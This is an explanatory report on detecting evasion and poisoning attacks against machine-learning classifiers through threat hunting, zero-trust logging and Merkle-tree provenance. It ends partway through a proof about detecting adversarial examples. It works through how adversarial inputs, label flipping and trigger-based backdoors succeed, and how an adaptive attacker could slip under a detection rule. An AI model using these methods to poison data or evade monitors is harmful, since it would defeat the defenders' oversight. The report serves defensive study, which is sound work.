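# Detecting evasion and poisoning attacks on machine learning systems through automated threat hunting

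## Evasion, poisoning, threat hunting and zero trust explained

Machine learning models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Organisations use them to filter spam, recognise malicious files, check faces against identity documents and answer questions in plain language. Learning from examples introduces its own weaknesses. In an *evasion attack*, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. In a *poisoning attack*, someone changes the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves.

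Both attacks can succeed without setting off an alarm, because the model keeps taking inputs and returning answers as usual. To find them, defenders have to search the system's *telemetry*, its records of activity such as logins, data changes and queries to the model. *Threat hunting* means searching these records for attacks that raised no alarm, and in *automated* threat hunting, software runs the searches. The results depend on what the network records. A *zero-trust architecture*, a network design that checks every request, even those from inside the network, produces many of the records a hunter would want.

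### How evasion works: a toy malware detector

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "malicious" and "legitimate". It works on *features*, which are measured properties of the input written as numbers. Most classifiers combine the features into a single score and compare it with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses a threshold of zero, so a score below zero means "legitimate" and any other score means "malicious". Training adjusts the numbers in the scoring formula until the classifier's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples.

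Take a malware detector with two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Feature a measures how much suspicious code a file contains, and feature b how much ordinary content. Training has produced this formula:

score = 2a − b − 1

A file with a = 1 and b = 0.5 scores 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. The attacker trims some of the suspicious code and pads the file with harmless material, moving each feature by 0.2. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the score is 1.6 − 0.7 − 1 = −0.1, and the file passes. If the file still does its damage when opened, the attacker has made an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often slightly, to cause such an error.

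Small changes are enough because their effects add up. Lowering a by 0.2 takes 0.4 off the score, and raising b by 0.2 takes off another 0.2. The total grows with the number of features, so in a detector with 1,000 features, each weighted 1 or −1, shifting every feature by only 0.001 can move the score by a full point. Image classifiers take far more than 1,000 inputs.

Real attackers usually have less freedom than this. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it, and that an addition may change several features at once. Under that restriction the toy file could never pass, because a stays at 1 and the score, 1 − b, does not fall below zero. The PDF malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues tested were still easy to evade.

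The altered file only just passes, and a defender could catch it by lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.2, but the detector would then also flag every harmless file with a score between −0.2 and 0. Biggio and colleagues expect a competent attacker to anticipate this and aim for a score well below the threshold. They also expect the attacker to favour changes that make the file resemble known legitimate ones, since a classifier's scores are unpredictable for inputs unlike anything in its training data. A careful attacker therefore has a reason to make the input look ordinary, which makes evasion harder to find by looking for strange inputs.

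### The standard taxonomy, and the forms of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Evasion happens at deployment, when the finished model is in use, and poisoning happens during training. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a language model reads. Like evasion, it changes only the input to a finished model, but it works by passing off untrusted text as commands, and the taxonomy classifies it separately.

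*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates poisoning with a spam filter. A dishonest company floods an inbox with junk mail that mentions a competitor's name. The filter learns to associate the name with spam, and the competitor's genuine, unaltered messages start to land in the spam folder. In the toy detector, the equivalent would be bad training data that lowers a's weight from 2 to 1.4. The original malicious file, unaltered, then scores 1.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.1 and passes.

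Poisoning takes three main forms, which differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change.

Some attackers try to make a model useless by degrading its overall performance. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate poisoning. A simple method is to flip labels, for example by labeling dogs as parrots and parrots as dogs in the training data. The attacker may have to flip a large share of the labels to do much harm, and anyone who monitors ordinary performance figures will usually notice the drop in accuracy.

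*Targeted poisoning* causes one or a few chosen errors, such as passing a particular malicious file or matching a particular face to the wrong person. The model still handles other inputs correctly, so its accuracy on test data stays high and doesn't reveal the attack. Much of the research concerns "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct, so a person who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

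A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain *trigger* is in the input. The trigger may be a word, a pattern or some other condition. In the experiment that introduced the idea, which Cinà and colleagues recount, a traffic-sign classifier learned to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign bore a yellow sticker. The toy detector can show why a backdoor is so hard to notice. Give it a third feature, t, which equals 1 if the file contains a certain rare string and 0 if it does not, and suppose that poisoned training data has changed the formula to

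score = 2a − b − 1 − 2t

For any file without the string, t is 0 and the score is unchanged, so a test on ordinary files shows no difference. For a file with the string, even the worst case (a = 1, b = 0) scores 2 − 0 − 1 − 2 = −1, so every such file passes. The attacker has to act twice, first to get the poisoned examples into training and then to put the trigger into an input, which gives a hunter two chances to find evidence of the attack. Later designs make the search harder by using triggers that people cannot see or that differ from one input to the next.

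Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an attacker with access to the model's weights (the learned numbers, like the 2 and the −1 above) can change them directly. Vassilev and colleagues call this *model poisoning*. It is a particular concern when an organisation downloads a model that someone else trained, pays an outside firm to do the training, or uses federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model. A customer who outsources training may have clean data and still receive a backdoored model, so searching the data would find nothing.

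### What the attacker knows

How much an attacker knows about the model affects both the chance of success and the amount of evidence left behind. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's internals, and could use the toy formula to work out the smallest effective change by hand. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Cases in between, which the taxonomy calls gray-box, include an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case.

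A black-box attacker can make up for not knowing the model's internals in two ways. The first is to query the model repeatedly and watch how its answers change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, which the defender's system can log. The second is to train a substitute model on similar data and build an adversarial example against it, since such examples tend to work on other models too. An attacker who doesn't need the target's answers may send it only one input, leaving very little evidence in the query logs.

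An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs with the detector in mind. For example, an attacker who knows that the defender looks for bursts of similar queries can slow the queries down or spread them out. According to Vassilev and colleagues, research on evasion has repeatedly produced defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A detection rate measured against a non-adaptive attacker is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate against an adaptive one.

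### Measuring a detector of attacks

A tool that looks for attacks on a model is itself a classifier, with its own threshold for sorting cases into attacks and harmless ones. Its *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

Suppose a detector gives two attacks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives three harmless cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags one of the two attacks and no harmless cases. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags both attacks and one of the three harmless cases, for a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 33%. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the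 area under the curve. This area, the *AUROC*, equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The attack scores higher in five of the example's six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

None of these figures depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are attacks. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the alarms people have to check are false. An AUROC also averages over thresholds that no one would use in practice, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic, so the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is often more useful to a defender.

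### The hunting cycle

In most security monitoring, an analyst investigates after a log entry matches a rule for suspicious activity and triggers an alert. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) automate the first part of that investigation in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Their system runs prepared queries to get an overview of the logs, and a language model then picks further queries, extracts the evidence and gives a verdict on the alert. This may save analysts a good deal of time, but the system only investigates alerts, so it doesn't examine attacks that match no rule.

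*A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting* (2016), by the security company Sqrrl, describes hunting as a loop. The hunter forms a hypothesis about what an attacker might be doing, investigates it with search tools, identifies a pattern of attack, turns the pattern into an automatic check, and starts again with a new hypothesis. *A Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Threat Hunting* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes hunts by what prompts them: an anomaly in the data, intelligence about a threat, or a known attack technique.

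A hunt on the toy malware detector might go as follows.

- **Hypothesis.** Someone is sending the detector slightly different versions of one malicious file to find a version that passes.
- **Search.** The hunter looks in the query log for accounts that submitted many similar files and whose verdicts changed from "malicious" to "legitimate".
- **Finding.** One account submitted five files in a row with scores of 0.5, 0.35, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1. The features moved by 0.05 each time.
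- **Permanent rule.** From now on the system raises an alert when an account sends a run of near-identical files with steadily falling scores.

Each of the five files could be an ordinary submission on its own. The evidence is in their sequence, and judging a series of queries instead of a single one is called *stateful detection*. A hunt for poisoning works the same way but uses different records. Its hypothesis might be that someone added mislabelled files to the training data shortly before the model was last retrained, and the search would compare the recent additions with the accounts that made them.

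Some steps of the loop are much easier to automate than others. Computers have always run log searches, and a finished rule runs by itself. Sqrrl's *The Threat Hunting Reference Model Part 3* ties progress in automation to how routinely a team can hunt and how effectively it feeds the results back into its automated detection systems. Language models have recently taken over part of the writing between the search and the finished rule. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that reads threat reports, including their images, and drafts detection rules for cloud services with 92% precision (the share of its output that is correct) and 98% recall (the share of what it should have found that it did find). *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) presents a language model specialised for hunting and for writing detections, *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) connects a language model to the log-analysis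 product Splunk, and *CTI-REALM* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that write detection rules.

Forming the hypothesis is harder to automate. The same survey covers a benchmark that gave AI agents raw Windows logs, with no hint of what had happened, and asked them for the times of the malicious events. The leading models of the time failed badly. Drafting a rule from a report differs because the report's author has already worked out what the attack looked like. Most of this research also concerns intrusions into ordinary computers and cloud services, so someone hunting for evasion or poisoning has to supply hypotheses about models and needs logs of the model's queries and training data.

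### The parts of a zero-trust architecture

Traditional corporate networks put their defences at the edge. A user who logged in from inside could reach a broad range of systems, and so could an attacker who got past the edge. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference document on the subject (SP 800-207), assumes that an attacker is already present on the network. It compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one security check and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the check close to each protected resource. A user gets access for one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task requires, and access to one resource does not give access to another.

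Three components handle each request. The *policy engine* decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by issuing any session credentials and ordering the connection opened or closed. The *policy enforcement point* sits between the user and the resource, and it opens, monitors and ends the connection.

Suppose an engineer wants to add files to the store that holds the malware detector's training data. The enforcement point receives the request and forwards it to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine bases its decision on the engineer's identity and past behavior, the store's rules, outside reports of current threats, and whether the laptop has its security updates. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up the session and the enforcement point lets the traffic through. The administrator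 can end the session later, for instance after a time-out or a security alert.

Zero trust also produces records that a threat hunter can use. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to collect as much information as possible about their devices, traffic and access requests. Their design includes a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers security records in one place for later analysis. To defend against poisoning, Cinà and colleagues similarly recommend restricting who may modify training data, monitoring the system continuously, and keeping an audit trail of who handled which data so that the defender can identify the culprit after an attack. Such a trail contributes to *provenance*, the verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it.

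The architecture was not designed for machine learning, although later guidance applies it to AI. Its policy engine checks the requester, the device and the rules, so an authorised engineer who uploads a mislabelled file will normally get through. Rose and colleagues also exclude anonymous public users from their principles because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on strangers, though it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers. The hunter therefore has much weaker evidence about who sent what when anyone can query a model without an account.

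The table shows where each attack can leave traces. A dash means that the attack may leave none there. The access log covers only systems that the defender controls. If an attacker alters a public website and a developer then downloads training data from it, the log will record the download but nothing about the attacker.

| Attack | Input | Query log | Training data | Model weights | Access log |
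|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with a substitute model | Altered input | Perhaps a single query | – | – | Account that sent it |
| Evasion by repeated queries | Altered input | Run of similar queries | – | – | Account or accounts behind the run |
| Poisoning that degrades the model | – | Errors of many kinds | Many bad examples | Broad changes | Who added or changed data |
| Targeted poisoning | – | One or a few wrong answers | A few examples, often with plausible labels | Slight changes | Who added or changed data |
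| Backdoor from poisoned data | Trigger | Wrong answers when the trigger is present | Examples with the trigger | Hidden response to the trigger | Who added or changed data |
| Direct change to the weights | Trigger, if there is one | Depends on the change | – | Altered values | Who replaced or edited the model |

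## What a zero-trust architecture lets defenders see and verify

A threat hunter can search only the records a system is configured to keep. Advice on what an AI system should record comes from government standards, official guidance and design papers, which rest mostly on expert judgement. They don't measure how many attacks a system built to their recommendations would catch. Measuring that requires testing complete systems.

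### Government guidance on AI systems, data and logs

NIST is writing a supplement on AI to its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 security outcomes such as having tested backups. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), goes through the outcomes one by one, adds considerations for AI and proposes a priority from 1 (the highest) to 3. It gives logging top priority throughout. The records it recommends include requests, responses, whether each response complied with policy, and settings such as detection thresholds. If a malicious file gets past the toy detector, a hunter needs the logged settings to tell whether the file changed or someone moved the threshold.

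Elsewhere in the draft, Megas and colleagues suggest logging the traffic of AI systems separately, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. They also suggest monitoring inputs for adversarial examples and keeping protected backups of clean training data and validated models to recover from poisoning. They describe prioritization as subjective and based on field observations and expert opinion.

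Readers of the draft asked for more on zero trust. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in May, sets out three ways to respond. NIST could leave the draft largely as it was and refer readers to its existing zero-trust publications, add a short section on the subject, or work zero-trust considerations into selected outcomes. It prefers the last, on the grounds that tying each principle to a specific outcome makes the guidance easier to act on. Candidate outcomes include access control, data integrity and provenance, and continuous monitoring. The essay leaves open what AI requires of zero trust beyond established practice.

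NIST had not published a newer draft by mid-November 2026, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST is also preparing more detailed guidance that selects items from its general catalogue of security controls and adapts them for different kinds of AI. According to the slides for the May session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the volume on predictive AI, which includes malware detectors, is scheduled for 2026 or early 2027.

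In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*. They recommend that organisations track where training data came from, sign the original version, and have anyone who later changes it sign the revision. They also recommend an append-only record of changes, which people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed.

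In May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) rescinded the 2021 logging requirements for US federal agencies. Its memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), tells agencies to prioritise two objectives. The first is continuous monitoring of network activity. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the second covers threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, and that each agency must submit a new logging plan built around both. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) interprets the memo as requiring agencies to use their logs, not just keep them.

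A network log may show that an account contacted a model but not what the account sent or how the model scored it. NIST's general guide to log management may eventually cover these details. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering adding material on model life-cycle events, telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence.

### A proposed design in four layers

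*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, proposes a more complete design. It notes that NIST's zero-trust standard, SP 800-207, does not mention model files, the provenance of training data or attacks on a model in use. The design gives datasets and models their own verifiable identities, alongside those of users and devices, and places policy enforcement points in four layers.

The *data layer* covers the path from a file's source to the training set. When a new file arrives for the malware detector, an enforcement point authenticates the source and checks the file's integrity. The system then records each transformation of the file and checks the file again before training.

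The *model supply chain layer* covers the finished model and everything that went into it. The builder signs the model with a key held in dedicated hardware, and the system verifies the signature every time it loads the model. The model comes with a bill of materials, a structured inventory that lists a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint), the software the model depends on, the signer's identity and a pointer to the history of the training data. A hunter who finds bad data can use these pointers to find the models trained on it.

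The *pipeline layer* protects the code and computers that run training, testing and deployment. Staff review changes to the pipeline's configuration, and separate training and production environments limit how far an intruder can get. Sensitive training can run in hardware that isolates it from the rest of the machine.

The *inference layer* covers the model in use. Its enforcement point authenticates whoever sends a query and limits how many they can send. Monitoring software checks for changes to the model in memory and for inputs that look adversarial.

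Most of these checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a signature is valid. The preprint combines three of them into a "model integrity score" by multiplying the results for the weights, the model's architecture and an inventory of the cryptography it relies on. Each result is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so any mismatch makes the score 0.

*Zero Trust for AI Systems* describes judging whether an input is adversarial as probabilistic filtering, and acknowledges that it slows the system's answers. As a compromise, it suggests running light checks before the model answers and deeper ones afterwards. The deeper checks examine logged queries, much as a threat hunter does, so they may find an attack only after it has succeeded. The preprint illustrates the design with a scenario but does not test it against attackers.

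### Using MITRE ATLAS to form hypotheses

A hunt needs a hypothesis, and for attacks on AI an obvious source is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Each technique has a name and an identifier. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* links some of them to controls and to the records those controls produce. The table gives a possible hypothesis for each of five of these techniques, using the malware detector as the target.

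| ATLAS technique | Hypothesis | Records to search |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | An account changed labels so that one kind of malware would pass | Dataset hashes, log of data changes |
| ML Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | A downloaded model differs from the one its publisher signed | Signatures, download log |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Someone edited the weights after testing | Hashes from each load, log of model changes |
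| ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | An account is testing variants of one malicious file | Query log |
| ML Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Someone copied the model to prepare an attack elsewhere | Access log for stored models |

The last row is useful against evasion that leaves little trace in the query log, because a model's theft may be easier to detect than the single adversarial file the thief later sends.

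A catalogue describes known techniques, so a hunter who relies on it alone for hypotheses will not look for new ones. Nor does an entry show that anyone is using the technique against a particular organisation. The preprint's table of threats also covers poisoning more specifically than evasion. It has separate rows for data poisoning, model tampering and prompt injection, but puts evasion under the general heading of external attackers, where the suggested controls are authentication, rate limits and anomaly detection.

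### How a Merkle tree reveals a changed label

To test the hypothesis in the first row, the hunter has to know whether any labels changed. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, and finding two files with the same hash should be infeasible.

Rehashing an entire dataset after every small change would be slow. For very large datasets that keep changing, *Zero Trust for AI Systems* recommends structures such as Merkle trees, together with snapshots at set points during training. A *Merkle tree* condenses the hashes of many records into a single value, the root, in four steps.

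1. Join each file to its label and hash the two together. The result is a leaf of the tree.
2. Pair up neighbouring leaves and hash each pair to get a parent.
3. Pair up the parents in the same way, and continue until one value is left. This is the root.
4. Sign the root, along with the date and the version of the dataset.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so take a toy version whose values run from 0 to 96. Let a number c stand for a file's content, and let the label l be 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "legitimate". The toy rules are

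leaf = (7c + 31l) mod 97

parent = (5 × left + 11 × right) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Suppose that four files have contents 12, 25, 40 and 60, and that the first and third are malicious. Someone then changes the third label to "legitimate".

| Part of the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Leaf 2 | 78 | 78 |
| Leaf 3 | 20 | 86 |
| Leaf 4 | 32 | 32 |
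| Parent of leaves 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 |
| Parent of leaves 3 and 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Root | 12 | 53 |

The third leaf was (280 + 31) mod 97 = 20. Without the 31 for a malicious label, it is 280 mod 97 = 86, which changes its parent and then the root. The content of the file is still 40, so a system that hashed only the files would have missed the attack. For the same reason, the leaf should also include anything else that affects training, such as the weight given to each example.

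The tree also shows where the change is. Starting from the root, the hunter compares the old and new values of the two parents. The left parent's values match, so everything under it is intact. The right parent's values differ, and one more comparison leads to leaf 3. In a tree with about a million leaves, the path from the root to a changed record has 20 steps.

The toy function has only 97 possible values, so it would often give two different datasets the same root. The widely used SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. Signatures, like hashes, depend on sound cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the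 algorithms.

If the account that edits labels can also sign the tree's root, an attacker who controls that account can change a label, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. The account therefore must not have access to the signing key. The training program should also compute the root from the files it loads, because an earlier check would miss any changes made since.

For audits, *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes a "dataset authenticity index", the share of a dataset's segments that match their signed hashes. A value below 1 triggers an investigation in proportion to the shortfall, but the size of the shortfall is a poor guide to danger. If an attacker flips 100 labels among a million records and each record is its own segment, the index is 0.9999. If each segment holds 1,000 records, the same attack could produce an index anywhere from 0.9 to 0.999, depending on how the flipped labels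 are spread. The harm to the model may be the same in every case. Targeted poisoning also needs only a few examples, so any unexplained mismatch deserves a full investigation.

### A hunt for altered labels

Suppose the malware detector's training store holds a million files, 200,000 of them labeled "malicious". The hypothesis is that a service account, one used by a program instead of a person, altered some of the labels. The account runs a nightly job that imports new files.

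The hunter starts with two signed roots, one from the last retraining and one from the following Friday. The hunter verifies both signatures and finds that the roots differ. This difference alone doesn't prove an attack, since analysts correct labels every day. The hunter then compares the two trees and finds 1,240 records in which only the label has changed.

Next, the hunter searches the enforcement point's log for writes to those records and groups them by identity.

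| Account | Labels changed | Malicious to legitimate | Legitimate to malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 410 | 198 | 212 |
| Analyst B | 390 | 201 | 189 |
| Import service | 440 | 432 | 8 |
| Total | 1,240 | 831 | 409 |

All 1,240 changes have matching writes in the log. A changed record in the tree without a matching write would have been a more serious problem for the hunter, because it would have meant that someone had bypassed the enforcement point or tampered with the log. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to consider protecting logs against tampering.

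The hunter then matches the writes to the shifts in label counts. The number of malicious labels has fallen by 422, or about 0.2%, which is too small to notice on a chart of the totals. The analysts' changes nearly cancel out, while the import service removed 424 more malicious labels than it added. The pattern is clear in the counts by malware family. One family went from 600 malicious examples to 180, and the import service made all 420 changes.

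There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a bug in the import job or a threat data supplier's decision that the family was harmless. An analyst therefore re-examines a sample of the 420 files and finds that the sampled files are malicious. The access log also records a login to the service account from a laptop that has never run the import job, which gives investigators a specific device and time to look into.

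To undo the damage, the hunter restores the 440 labels from the earlier signed snapshot, keeps the analysts' 800 corrections, and has the signing service sign a new root. Restoring the data does not repair models already trained on the altered version, so the hunter uses the bills of materials to find them, and the team withdraws them and retrains from the restored data. Going back to an older model is quicker, but Megas and colleagues warn that older versions may share the flaw that prompted the rollback. Here, the earlier model is safe from these particular changes because its training ended before they began.

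Finally, the hunter saves the search as a rule with two conditions. The system raises an alert if an account with no labelling role changes any existing label, or if an account makes at least 50 label changes in a week and more than 90% of them go in the same direction. The import service meets both conditions, with 98% of its changes in one direction, while the analysts, at about 50%, meet neither. A legitimate bulk correction would also meet the second condition, so a person still has to review the alerts.

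An adaptive attacker could avoid meeting the second condition by making fewer than 50 changes, or by flipping unimportant labels in the opposite direction to balance the counts. The first condition would still catch either trick if it came from the import service. Removing the service's permission to change existing labels, which it never needed, would be better still. An attacker who took over an analyst's account could use both tricks without meeting either condition.

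### The gap between authenticated and harmless

The hunt worked because the tampering happened after the data had a signed root and came from an account with no reason to change labels. An attack that changes labels before the root is signed, from an account that has a reason to change them, can pass every check and succeed.

In an evasion attack, a registered customer submits the altered file from the toy example, using a laptop with all its security updates. The policy engine approves the request because the customer's identity and device are valid and the rules allow it. The model's weights match their signed hash, so the model integrity score is 1. The detector passes the file. The log records the successful attack accurately, but nothing distinguishes it from the entries around it.

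An attacker can also poison data before anyone signs it, for instance on a public website that a developer downloads from. The organisation then hashes and signs the poisoned files, so they pass every later integrity check and the dataset authenticity index is at its maximum of 1. The signature could delay discovery of the poisoning if staff take "verified" to mean "safe".

Identity records have a similar weakness, since a log entry shows which credentials someone used, but that person may have stolen them. The problem is worse for AI agents, which can use valid credentials while following instructions from a prompt injection. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes giving each agent an identity linked to its user's and authorising each of its actions separately. NIST suggests keeping logs that connect an agent's actions to the requests behind them. Both measures limit what a hijacked agent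 can do and help investigators reconstruct what it did, but neither stops a harmful action that the agent has permission to take.

NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. Megas and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary encryption and backups for stored data. Federal practitioners at a roundtable, summarised in ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, put data poisoning and adversarial manipulation among the risks that extend beyond traditional zero trust. These positions are compatible because ordinary controls can protect a dataset from unauthorised changes but cannot determine whether its contents will teach a model something harmful. That requires other tools, such as statistical filters for poisoned data, which give probabilistic results.

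Advocates of zero trust can reply that identity and provenance make the rest of this job much easier, though they were never supposed to do it alone. In the worked hunt, identity and provenance cut a million records down to 1,240 and then to 440, all from one account. They also help with data poisoned before signing. Once someone finds a single bad file, a defender can use its provenance record to trace its source, everything else from that source and every model trained on the file. For evasion, an authenticated query log lets the defender group queries by account, which stateful detection needs, and then block the account responsible.

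The reply is convincing for recovery and for attacks that leave a series of traces. It is weaker for discovery, because defenders start looking for a bad source only after something else has raised suspicion. A single adversarial file that gets past the model, or a few plausible-looking training examples from a trusted supplier, may never raise any.

It also depends on better records than many organisations have. Practitioners at ATARC's roundtable described federal data as scattered across separate systems, with inconsistent structures and gaps in classification and tagging. A hunter working with such data might find a changed label but be unable to trace the file's origin.

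## Mathematical limits on detection

Even with complete records, a threat hunter has to pick out a few attacks from a great deal of ordinary activity. One limit on detection follows from simple arithmetic and applies to every detector. Other limits are theorems about particular kinds of detector and model, and rest on assumptions that a real defender can sometimes avoid.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

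Suppose that a system handles N queries a day and that a share p of them are attacks, so p is the base rate. A detector with a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f raises N × p × t real alerts and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Dividing the real alerts by the total cancels N and gives a form of Bayes' rule:

share of alerts that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a system receives 10 million queries a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag 99 of the attacks and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless queries. Only about one alert in 1,000 will be a real attack. An analyst who spent a minute on each alert would need more than 200 eight-hour days to get through one day's alerts.

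Raising the true positive rate to 100% would add only one real alert, so lowering the false positive rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the number of false alerts would have to fall to 99. That requires a false positive rate of 99 / 9,999,900, or about one in 100,000, which is about one-thousandth of the detector's 1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to ordinary computers. The paper's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alerts are real. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in places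 such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false.

Combining independent signals can reduce false alerts. Suppose three detectors, each with the same 99% and 1% rates, examine the input, the account's past queries and the device. The system raises an alert only when every detector in use flags an attack.

| Detectors that must agree | Attacks flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
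|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3 | 97 | 10 | 91% |

Each detector multiplies the odds that an alert is real by t/f, which is 99 here. The calculation assumes that a harmless query that sets off one detector is no more likely than other harmless queries to set off the next. In practice, an unusual but legitimate file from a new customer may set off all three. If a tenth of the harmless queries that one detector flags also set off another, two detectors leave 10,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. Requiring agreement also helps an adaptive attacker, who can prevent the alert by evading any one detector.

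A defender can change the numbers that go into Bayes' rule, though the rule has no assumption that a defender can avoid. A good hypothesis raises the base rate, as in the hunt for altered labels, where over a third of the records left to examine were suspect. Grouping queries by account also helps. If the 10 million queries came from 50,000 accounts and a single account sent all 100 attacks, a detector that judged accounts instead of queries, with the same error rates, would raise about 500 false alerts a day. Only 0.2% of its alerts would be real, but a team could plausibly check them all.

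### Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting an adversarial example is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector can refuse to answer. A detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, but the classifier may be very slow.

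The proof needs a measure of distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is *robust* at distance ε around a clean input if it labels that input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr's classifier uses such a detector.

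1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of whatever the search finds. If it finds nothing, guess.

Suppose files lie along a line, with a malicious file at 0 and a detector that is robust within a distance of 0.4 from it. An attacker alters the file, moving it to 0.2, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 0 and 0.4 for a file the detector accepts. The search will find one, because the detector accepts the original at 0. If it finds a different accepted file first, that file is also within 0.4 of the original, so the detector labels it malicious too. The classifier therefore labels the altered file correctly without knowing which file was the original.

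The general proof has the same steps. Let x be a clean input around which the detector is robust at distance ε, and let y be an altered version within ε/2 of x. If the detector labels y, the label is correct because y is within ε of x. If the detector rejects y, the classifier searches within ε/2 of y for an input the detector accepts. The search must succeed because x is such an input. Anything it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the detector's label for it is correct. The classifier can therefore fail at distance ε/2 only around inputs where the detector fails at ε.

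A similar argument turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. It can lose some accuracy on clean inputs, since it also rejects those near a boundary between labels.

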